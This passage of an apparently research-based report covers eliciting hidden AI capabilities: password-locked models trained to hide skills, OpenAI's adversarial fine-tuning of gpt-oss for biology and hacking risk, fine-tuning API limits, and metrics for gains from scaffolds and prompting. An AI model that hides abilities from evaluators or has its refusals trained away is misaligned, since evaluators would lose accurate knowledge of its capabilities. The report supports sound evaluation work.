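The experiments may also have made the hidden ability easier to find. For most tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained a separate strong model to do the task well, then trained the locked model to imitate it when the password was present. This probably made strong performance easier to elicit than it would be in a model that had picked up the skill incidentally in pre-training. The researchers had also trained the weaker model to imitate the strong one, so its answers were at least genuine attempts at the task, which reinforcement learning could improve. Reinforcement learning might have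 nothing to improve in a natural model that never attempts the dangerous task.

To find out how much the method of locking matters, the researchers trained small models with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some of these models after training and trained others in the locked state from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level of recovery, but the number was still small. This suggests that hiding an ability from the start of training doesn't make it much harder to recover. The result is weak evidence about large language models, though, because the task and the models were simple.

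Redwood Research argues that the exact mechanism should matter less if there is a good general reason to expect fine-tuning to work, and that experiments with several very different kinds of underperformance would support that reason. But in every such experiment, researchers can only check whether elicitation reaches a level of performance they have already seen, such as the score with the password. If a model has an ability that nobody knows how to bring out, they have no such score to compare with.

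These results therefore make some failed attempts better evidence than others that a model lacks an ability. If an evaluator has good demonstrations of a task that people know how to do, and a model still fails after fitting them, the ability probably wasn't hidden behind a simple rule. Failure is much weaker evidence when the ability exceeds those of the available demonstrators, because the evaluator then has to rely on imperfect demonstrations or reinforcement learning, the methods that sometimes failed in the experiments.

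### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous others might be able to make it in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an actor with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The actor can do substantial further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To represent such an actor, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software.

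They compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Biology: questions about practical know-how | One percentage point above o3 |
| Biology: three other internal tests | Below o3 |
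| Biology: four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity: professional-level hacking exercises | Slightly above the original model, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Cybersecurity: five simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as every other model tested |

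During training, the biology scores rose substantially on many of the tests. Part of the rise came from questions that the released model had declined to answer, so not all of it represents new skill. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created training data specifically for that weakness.

The original model had not refused any of the cybersecurity tasks, so refusals could not account for any change there. Training on 264 easier hacking exercises made little difference. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general problems with working as an agent, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent. Web access didn't help much either. The agent didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and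 browsing provided useful information in only 4%.

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, but it didn't help. They then had gpt-oss rewrite the solutions in its own words, in case the unfamiliar style was the problem, and the scores still didn't improve. This makes a mismatch of style a less likely explanation, but a mismatch of strategy is still possible because rewording a solution doesn't change its steps. None of the additional methods for the hacking exercises, including choosing the best of several proposed actions, added more than four percentage points. The team estimated from a curve fitted to the existing results that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

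According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group decided that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. METR (2025) reviewed the methodology for OpenAI but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing it was a good idea.

The lack of improvement from training in cybersecurity is better evidence about further training than about everything an attacker could try. The training set was fairly small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. The agents also used a basic scaffold. If they failed because they ran out of time or misused their tools, a better scaffold might help where more training had not. In biology, Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful abilities depend on knowledge rather than reasoning, so an actor might gain more from additional pre-training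 on the right documents, but they found no sign that such a gain would be easy. OpenAI had removed about half of the material in several biology datasets before pre-training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on the full datasets.

The team didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. That bias is reassuring about how much danger the release added in 2025, but the other models' worst-case abilities remain unknown.

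Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and those people can apply any training method that appears later. Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't assemble testers who match the future efforts of the whole machine-learning community. Actors more skilled than typical users are also a concern. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team could modify a model and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

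The Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI recommend in their framework that developers treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. The two organizations say such tests give tighter upper bounds on what a model could do than ordinary prompting. But the tests give an upper bound only if the testers are at least as capable as the people who will later modify the model. Otherwise the result is another lower bound, though a higher one than prompting alone would give.

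### What a fine-tuning API leaves out

An evaluator outside the company that owns a closed model may be able to fine-tune it only through an API. Typically, the evaluator uploads training examples, the company trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the evaluator can then prompt that copy. This is enough for some useful tests. In the password-locked experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often worked, and an API usually allows that. If the model succeeds after this training, the result is as valid as it would be if the evaluator had access to the weights.

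A failure is harder to interpret. The evaluator usually can't change the optimisation method or choose which weights to train, and may see little more than a summary of the training loss. They may therefore be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the company's standard training procedure was unsuitable. Redwood Research suggests two possible precautions against interference with the training, adding noise to the model or training only parts of it, but an evaluator normally needs the weights for both.

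An evaluator working through an API also couldn't run some of the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss unless the API supported them. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning while it used a browser or terminal, so it could learn from the results of its own actions. If the API accepts only written examples, the evaluator can't reproduce this training or measure what large-scale additional pre-training would add. If the company offering the API screens uploaded data for dangerous content, the evaluator may have to train on harmless substitutes, which makes the results less direct evidence about the threat.

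An API also hides the model's internal activity. With full access, researchers can look for signs that a model represents the right answer internally even when it writes a wrong one. They can also change the internal activity to see whether the output improves, edit individual weights, or merge the model with another. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight systems require access to the weights and internal states, because anyone who downloads such a model can modify it in all these ways.

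How much these restrictions matter depends on what access an attacker has to the model. If the company keeps the weights secure, an outside attacker can only do what the API allows, so the evaluator has similar means. If the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can use methods that the evaluator couldn't try.

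## Expressing different gains on one scale

METR's enhancements added 8 percentage points to GPT-4's score, and AHE added 7.3 points to GPT-5.4's. These gains don't show which work achieved more, because the tasks and starting scores (30% and 69.7%) were different. To compare such gains, researchers can rescale the scores or estimate how much extra training or how many months of progress would have had the same effect.

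### Points, failures and odds

An enhancement that raises a score from 90% to 95% and one that raises it from 50% to 55% both gain 5 points. But the first halves the failures a user sees, while the second removes only a tenth of them.

The share of failures removed is therefore a better unit near 100%. For a rise from $s$ to $s'$ it is

$$\frac{s'-s}{1-s}=\frac{0.95-0.90}{1-0.90}=50\%.$$

Measuring a gain by the share of failures it eliminates is misleading when success rates are near zero. A model that improves from 1% to 6% succeeds six times as often but fails only about 5% less often.

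The log-odds scale is symmetric around 50%. The odds of success at a score of $s$ are $s/(1-s)$, which is 9 to 1 at 90% and 19 to 1 at 95%. The natural logarithm of the odds rises from 2.20 to 2.94, a gain of about 0.75. The table takes the gain from 90% to 95%, measured in each of the three units, and applies it to other starting scores.

| Starting score | 5 points more | Half the failures removed | Log-odds 0.75 higher |
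|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 50.5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 68% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

There is also a practical reason to use log-odds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting an S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores. If $A_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ the steepness of that benchmark's curve, then

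$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha_b\,(A_m-D_b).$$

On one benchmark, equal rises in log-odds then correspond to equal rises in capability, whatever the starting score. The same rise in log-odds can correspond to different rises in capability on different benchmarks, because the steepness $\alpha_b$ varies. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to 0.19 units of capability if $\alpha_b$ is 4, and 0.37 if it is 2.

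Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and faulty tasks distort them near those values. If 4 tasks in 100 have graders that reject every correct answer, the model in the example went from 90 to 95 successes on 96 sound tasks, and its log-odds rose by 1.85 rather than the 0.75 calculated from all 100 tasks.

Rescaling can't recover progress that the tasks don't cover. A harness that helps only with tasks of two to four hours will produce a large gain on a benchmark full of such tasks, and none on a benchmark without them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove that an improvement confined to a gap between the difficulties of a benchmark's questions can go undetected however many times the evaluator repeats the test. They also found that question difficulty was unevenly spread in many of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined. In ten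 of them, the questions' difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to be evenly spread.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Training compute offers a unit that doesn't belong to any one benchmark. It is the amount of arithmetic that a developer's computers do to train a model, and models trained with more of it generally perform better. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. If the enhanced model had training compute $C$, and the plain model would need $C'$ to reach the same score, then

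$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

Suppose that ten times more training compute adds 10 points to the plain model's score, and that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. An enhancement worth 7 points then satisfies

$$7=10\,\log_{10}\frac{C'}{C},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C'}{C}=10^{0.7}\approx 5.$$

The gain depends heavily on how much the plain model improves with more compute. If ten times more compute added only 2 points, the same 7-point enhancement would have a gain of $10^{3.5}$, or about 3,200. A very large gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful, or that extra training hardly helps with the task.

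### The survey of 2023

The best-known estimates are from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They sorted enhancements into five types and used published results to estimate the gains, without running experiments of their own. The table gives one example of each type. "Running cost" is the computing cost of an answer, as a multiple of the cost without the enhancement.

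| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | 80× |
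| Solution choice | A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1× |

Most of these figures are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. For instance, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier outscored the 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26.

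When no pair of models allowed a direct comparison, the gain was sometimes estimated by fitting a line to scores against the logarithm of compute. In one study, training a verifier on people's judgements of each reasoning step, rather than on final answers alone, added 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher, so the gain was estimated to be equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

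The headline result in Epoch AI's article of the same title is that some techniques give gains of 5 to 20 times at less than 1% of the cost of training. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and 1% of that is $500,000. Some of the fine-tuning cost under 0.01%, or $5,000. Many organisations could therefore afford to enhance such a model, though few could afford to train one, so Davidson and colleagues argued for a safety margin in release decisions. The comparison leaves out labour. The step-by-step verifier needed very little compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which takes over 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

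Individual estimates could change a lot with the models and tasks used. The original figure for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, and so inflated the estimated gain. With data from another family of models and mostly less mathematical tasks, Davidson and colleagues got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. The eighth gave no meaningful figure because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

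### What reasoning models changed

In 2023, users added chain of thought through a prompt, but OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other benchmarks and models mostly fell between 1 and 100 times, with a central value near 10, although the reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

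Epoch AI also tried to separate the effects of training and longer answers by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The two effects were roughly equal, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. This split rests on the assumption that the newer model was the older one with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed in those terms.

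An enhancement that users once supplied is now part of the plain model, so the figures from 2023 no longer describe what the same techniques would add. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) hypothesizes that the same is happening to scaffolds, because developers who train models inside a coding-agent loop teach them to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which scaffolds used to handle.

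The compute side of the ratio has also become harder to estimate. Developers now put substantial compute into post-training, and Epoch AI notes that they publish too little about it for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

### Objections to the metric

Estimating $C'$ usually means extending a curve beyond existing models, and the result depends on the shape of that curve. If the plain model's log-odds increase by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, the earlier rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of $10^{0.75}$, or about 5.6. Around 50%, the same curve adds about 24 percentage points per tenfold increase, so an analyst who extended a straight line upwards from scores in that region would get only $10^{5/24}$, or about 1.6. Epoch AI points out that for very large gains, the imagined training run may be impossible because there isn't enough text to train on.

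An enhancement's gain can also vary with scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and 26-fold at $3\times10^{16}$. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI measured gains directly on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, but the Transformer result is a reason not to assume that gains measured on small models hold for large ones.

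Gains also vary enormously between benchmarks, so a single figure for fine-tuning would be misleading. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results of the model trained on scientific papers, and estimated that its fine-tuning gave a gain of 1,700 on competition maths but 5 on school word problems. With majority voting added, the estimates were 1.2 million and 6. They called some of these estimates "implausibly high" and attributed this to the straight-line fit.

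Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn the estimates into a forecast, and had to decide how gains combine. They sorted their totals for the five types from largest to smallest, $G_0$ to $G_4$, and shrank the contribution of each successive type:

$$G_{\text{total}}=G_0\cdot G_1^{\,m}\cdot G_2^{\,m^2}\cdot G_3^{\,m^3}\cdot G_4^{\,m^4}.$$

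The constant $m$ was a guess. Multiplying their late-2023 totals of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16 would give about 860 million. The formula gives about 1,200 with $m=0.3$, 46,000 with their preferred 0.6, and 2.4 million with 0.8. They considered all three values defensible. The implied growth in the total gain ranged from about 4-fold to 40-fold a year.

There is little evidence on how gains combine. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, two gains in equivalent compute multiply exactly when their point gains add. In AHE, the three useful components added a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the full harness added 7.3. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the full harness was equivalent to about 5 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts about 13 times.

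Lifland and colleagues found one apparent exception. On questions that require several steps of research, they estimated a gain of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for both together, slightly more than the product of the two separate gains. But Davidson and colleagues had derived the same 400 from LATS's 39-point lead over ReAct. If the 400 already measures what LATS adds to ReAct, the two gains multiply by definition, and the case is not evidence of how gains from separate enhancements combine.

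Some abilities may be impossible to gain through more training compute. However much a model is trained, it needs a tool to read a file that someone wrote yesterday. Lifland and colleagues argued that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would probably struggle without internet access to beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. They also thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would mean that enhancements can't always replace training compute either.

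They concluded that the metric has "serious flaws" and tentatively recommended that future work track raw performance instead, especially over long periods. They still saw some value in it for measuring small changes, where the plain model's curve is well known and needs little extrapolation.

### Generations, horizons and months

Researchers can also compare a gain with the progress between released models, which avoids the need for hypothetical training runs. METR did this when it compared the gain from post-training with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" is 1.05 units, and o1-mini is about half a jump above GPT-4.

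Model generations are an easy unit to picture, but they vary in size because companies choose the names. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 0.56 units. The two models that Anthropic released as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, differ by 0.16 units.

Time horizons give a more regular unit. Ho and colleagues found that capability $A$ predicts a model's time horizon $h$ fairly well through

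$$h=e^{3.69A-4.58},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Doubling the horizon takes $\ln 2/3.69$, or 0.19 units, a little under a fifth of a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump. That is also what the rise from 90% to 95% is worth on a benchmark with a steepness of 4. With a steepness of 2, the same rise would correspond to a fourfold increase in the horizon.

To convert a longer horizon into months, an evaluator needs the doubling time $d$ of the trend across models. A harness that raises the horizon from $h$ to $h'$ is worth

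$$\text{months}=d\,\log_2\frac{h'}{h}.$$

If the doubling time $d$ is four months, the gain from a harness that doubles the horizon equals four months of progress, and the gain from one that raises it by half equals 2.3 months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, which implies a doubling time of 4.1 months. Their 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year implies doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months. This range does not include any error in the link between capability and horizon.

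The conversion assumes that the trend is steady, so that the horizon takes as long to double from ten minutes as from ten hours. It also assumes that the harness helps across the same range of tasks as a newer model would, but a harness tuned to one benchmark could double the horizon there and do nothing elsewhere. The result also depends on the success rate used, because a harness that doubles the 50% horizon might leave the 80% horizon unchanged.

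It also assumes that harness quality stayed constant over the period of the trend. If developers and evaluators improved their harnesses from year to year, the four-month doubling time partly reflects those improvements. For example, if harnesses accounted for a quarter of the growth in the logarithm of the horizon, the models alone would have doubled the horizon every 5.3 months, and a harness that doubles it would be worth 5.3 months of model progress rather than four.

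A compute-equivalent gain can also be converted into months, though with more uncertainty. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* discusses progress in units of "effective compute", the increase in scale that would match a given performance without any innovation. Epoch AI guesses that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. A fivefold gain therefore equals 8.4 months of such improvements at the central rate, and between 5 and 28 months across the interval. Developers also increase the compute they use, so the same gain would equal fewer months of overall progress in capability.

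## Whether better models leave less to elicit

Many of the gains described so far came from models that developers have since replaced. A common argument is that these gains shrink as models improve, because developers train each new model to do what once required users' prompts and scaffolds. As a result, the argument goes, elicitation by outsiders adds less, and an ordinary test comes closer to measuring the model's best possible performance. Each step of this argument can fail even if the one before it holds.

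### What developers have trained into models

Written reasoning is the clearest example of better models leaving less to elicit. Users once had to ask for it in the prompt, but reasoning models now produce it by default, so asking for it adds little.

Parts of agent scaffolds have become obsolete in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a written handover. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem in the same harness, so the resets were no longer needed.

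Other parts of scaffolds stayed useful for longer. In a later harness for building whole applications, described by an engineer at Anthropic, a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the finished program looking for bugs. With Opus 4.5, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 didn't need that division, so the engineer removed it. The engineer kept the planner because without it the model built applications with fewer features. The evaluator became unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone, but still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability. The engineer based these judgements on a small number of builds and did not measure success rates.

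Training can't always replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports experiments that ran small models inside scaffolds, recorded what each combination did, and trained student models on the records. On bracket-matching and box-pushing puzzles, students the same size as the original model stayed well below the scaffolded model, however much data or training they were given. Larger students narrowed the gap, and large enough ones did better than the scaffolded model. A same-size student could learn a simpler scaffold, at least on puzzles like those in its training data.

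The pattern was similar in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem. A student of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters, levelled off near 36% when answering in a single run. Letting training adjust more weights added only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

Gai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. On a map of one-way streets, for example, a scaffold can work out whether any route connects two places by keeping a list of the junctions it has reached and asking the model only whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true (that the class NL is not contained in TC⁰), no model with a fixed number of layers and a practical size can answer the route question for every map, either in one pass or with a chain of thought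 that grows only with the logarithm of the map's size.

A longer chain of thought can help, and current reasoning models write long ones. In an experiment with modular arithmetic, a model trained to write out more steps matched and then outperformed a scaffolded model that wrote fewer. A new generation of larger models that reason for longer could therefore do unaided what many of the previous generation's scaffolds did. It would still benefit from scaffolds too complex for it to reproduce. The experiments with student models may also understate what developers can achieve, because the student models learned by imitation and developers can also use reinforcement learning.

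### How trained reasoning made token budgets matter more

Building an elicitation technique into a model does not necessarily bring ordinary test results closer to the model's limit. Training models to reason made prompt wording matter less but made the token budget matter more. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. One recent model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million.

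The error from a small token budget therefore grows over time. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, and a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 6-fold at the small budget and 17-fold at the large one, nearly tripling the ratio between them. These figures are only illustrative, because AISI estimated the two trends over different periods. Still, an evaluator who keeps the same budget for every generation could miss more of each new model's ability, even if no prompt could improve the score.

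### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

The second step of the argument, that outside work adds less, is easier to test with scaffolds. In February 2026, METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. Many people had suspected that METR was underestimating time horizons by not using these products.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Token budget per run | Bootstrap samples in which the developer's scaffold did better |
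|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

The last column gives the percentage of bootstrap samples in which the developer's scaffold had the longer time horizon, not a success rate. If two scaffolds performed equally well, this percentage would typically be near 50%. A difference is statistically significant at the usual level only if the percentage is below 2.5% or above 97.5%. Claude Code and ReAct each had the longer horizon in about half the samples. Triframe beat Codex in about 85% of samples, which favours Triframe but could easily be due to chance.

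The percentages also don't measure the size of a difference, and there could be a large one even when the split is even. Suppose the ratio of the two horizons has a standard error of a factor of 1.5. An estimate of no difference would then be compatible with Claude Code making the horizon anywhere from 0.45 to 2.2 times as long. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.2 equals more than four months of progress.

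METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair to the products. It looked for tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds, read the records, and corrected the scores where the grader had rejected right answers for containing spaces or line breaks. Claude Code's results hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, and the preliminary estimate of the horizon barely changed.

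The products were still at some disadvantage. METR thinks its adapted versions were rough, and that a prompt telling the agents not to give up early might have improved their results moderately. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex, though METR doubts that switching would more than double the time horizon. People also mostly use these products interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks allow no human input. In one task that limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used up most of its queries on an automated script that didn't print the results.

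METR concluded that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models, and probably not for other recent ones. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the difference has shrunk, because METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its scaffold work on GPT-4 in 2024 had added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. General-purpose scaffolds may always have differed little on tasks like these.

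### A preregistered test on GAIA

Starace's GAIA study tested the shrinking-gap argument more directly. Before collecting any data, Starace published an analysis plan and predictions, including that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. The study ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one with a planner followed by an executor, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. It used 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2.

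The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software fault stopped many of the Claude runs, and the first two columns of results leave those runs out.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting stopped runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
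| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On Level 1, the prediction held within the Claude family, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of the three models, to 3 points for Opus, the strongest. It failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap in the study, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models, but not that they were smaller for stronger models.

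The 28-point figure may be too high because some runs are missing. Only 5,907 of the planned 6,255 runs finished, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. About a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs in the two more structured scaffolds were missing. Runs were lost when Anthropic's service returned a particular error after a failed attempt to fetch a web page, so the missing runs may have involved harder questions. If so, leaving them out would inflate those scaffolds' scores. Even if every missing run had failed, the gap would still have been 14 points.

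The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct used a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. For Opus, the two structured scaffolds, which had the same tools, performed almost equally well, raising the log-odds of success over ReAct by 1.20 and 1.29. Much of the 28 points could therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. Organisation had its clearest effect on the weakest model, Haiku. On Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% with the planner-then-executor scaffold, well below its score in the scaffold with a rater, which had the same tools.

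The study's most important weakness as evidence on the shrinking-gap argument is that Starace switched off the models' reasoning to control costs. A planner makes the model write out its thinking before it acts, which is roughly what developers had trained these models to do by themselves. The study therefore shows that scaffolds can still help a strong model without its trained reasoning, but not how much they would add with reasoning switched on.

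### Old models with good scaffolds against new models without

If scaffolds added little, a new model in a simple scaffold should soon overtake an older one in the best scaffold available. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* made this comparison on SWE-bench, using models released up to October 2025. Its chart plots the strongest model of each period in a simple ReAct agent against the strongest model in the best scaffold that anyone outside AISI had built for it.

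Historically, the newest models in the simple agent did not match the previous generation's best agent, so on this benchmark better scaffolding raised performance more than a generation of model progress did. The gap between the simple and best agents was largest in late 2024, when, according to AISI, scaffolding increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed.

AISI doesn't treat the recent convergence as proof that scaffolds are losing value. As scores approach 100%, the better agent has less room to lead. Scaffold builders also need time to adapt to a new model, so the gap may look small at release and grow later. The earlier, larger gap may overstate the value of scaffolds in general, because the best outside entry is the top result from many teams, some of which built their systems for this benchmark.

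### General and specialised scaffolds

AISI's and METR's results can both be right because they compared different kinds of scaffold. METR found little difference between simple general loops and products meant for almost any coding job, while AISI found a large difference between a simple loop and the best system available for one benchmark.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general and a specialised scaffold on the same games. The general agent, built on Codex, used the same code and prompts for the ARC-AGI-3 games, a set of labyrinths called AGI Maze, and Terminal-Bench. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, it scored below an agent built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent's advantage came from how it organised records and controlled play, not from extra rules or solutions. The general agent made up roughly 34% to 60% of the difference when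 a short script restarted the game after a loss, a step its instructions had already explained.

Elicitation also seems to add less on the kinds of task that developers have trained a model on heavily. Rodionov also instructed the general agent to stop and report when it got into difficulty, and a script then reminded it of the goal and let it continue. This raised average ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points and usually raised AGI Maze scores, but changed Terminal-Bench scores only slightly and in no consistent direction. One plausible reason is that developers train their models heavily on command-line work, which leaves fewer easy improvements there. The agent also used more tokens to make its gains in the games, so extra computation may explain part of them.

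*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) likewise links the gain from scaffolding to the errors a model still makes. Stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and all 72 runs beat that model's score without a scaffold, by an average of 27.5 points from a baseline of about 49%. The paper concludes that a stronger target model leaves less room for improvement, and that a scaffold then has to intervene more selectively to avoid spoiling correct answers. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) also predicts that complex scaffolds will add less as models improve, but it did not test this.

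The size of the gap also depends on which results an analyst picks. Without the stopped runs, the gap in the GAIA study averaged 15 points over the ten combinations of model and level, about half the 28 points in the headline. That average is still the difference between the worst scaffold and the best, so an evaluator who has already chosen a reasonable scaffold would usually gain less by switching to the best one. Subtracting the lowest of three noisy scores from the highest also exaggerates the true difference, which matters most for small gaps like GPT-5.5's.

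### Why a gap can grow before it shrinks

Goemans and colleagues claim that simple aids, such as basic tools, add less as models become more competent, but that complex systems can gain more from a stronger model. The same scaffold can produce both effects. Suppose a model has a fixed probability of making a mistake at each step of a task, any uncorrected mistake makes the run fail, and a scaffold with a checker corrects half of the mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the success rates are as follows.

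| Chance of a mistake per step | 20 steps, without and with the checker | Gain | 200 steps, without and with the checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% and 12% | 11 points | 0% and 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 36% and 60% | 24 points | 0% and 1% | 1 point |
| 1% | 82% and 90% | 9 points | 13% and 37% | 23 points |

On the short task, the middle model gains most, because the weakest still fails too often and the strongest rarely needs help. On the long task, only the strongest model gains much. The Claude results on GAIA look similar, with Opus gaining least on the easier questions and most on the harder ones. Anthropic's engineer likewise found that the evaluator remained useful only for the harder parts of a build. Someone who keeps using an old benchmark could therefore see the gains from elicitation shrink there while they grow on longer tasks.

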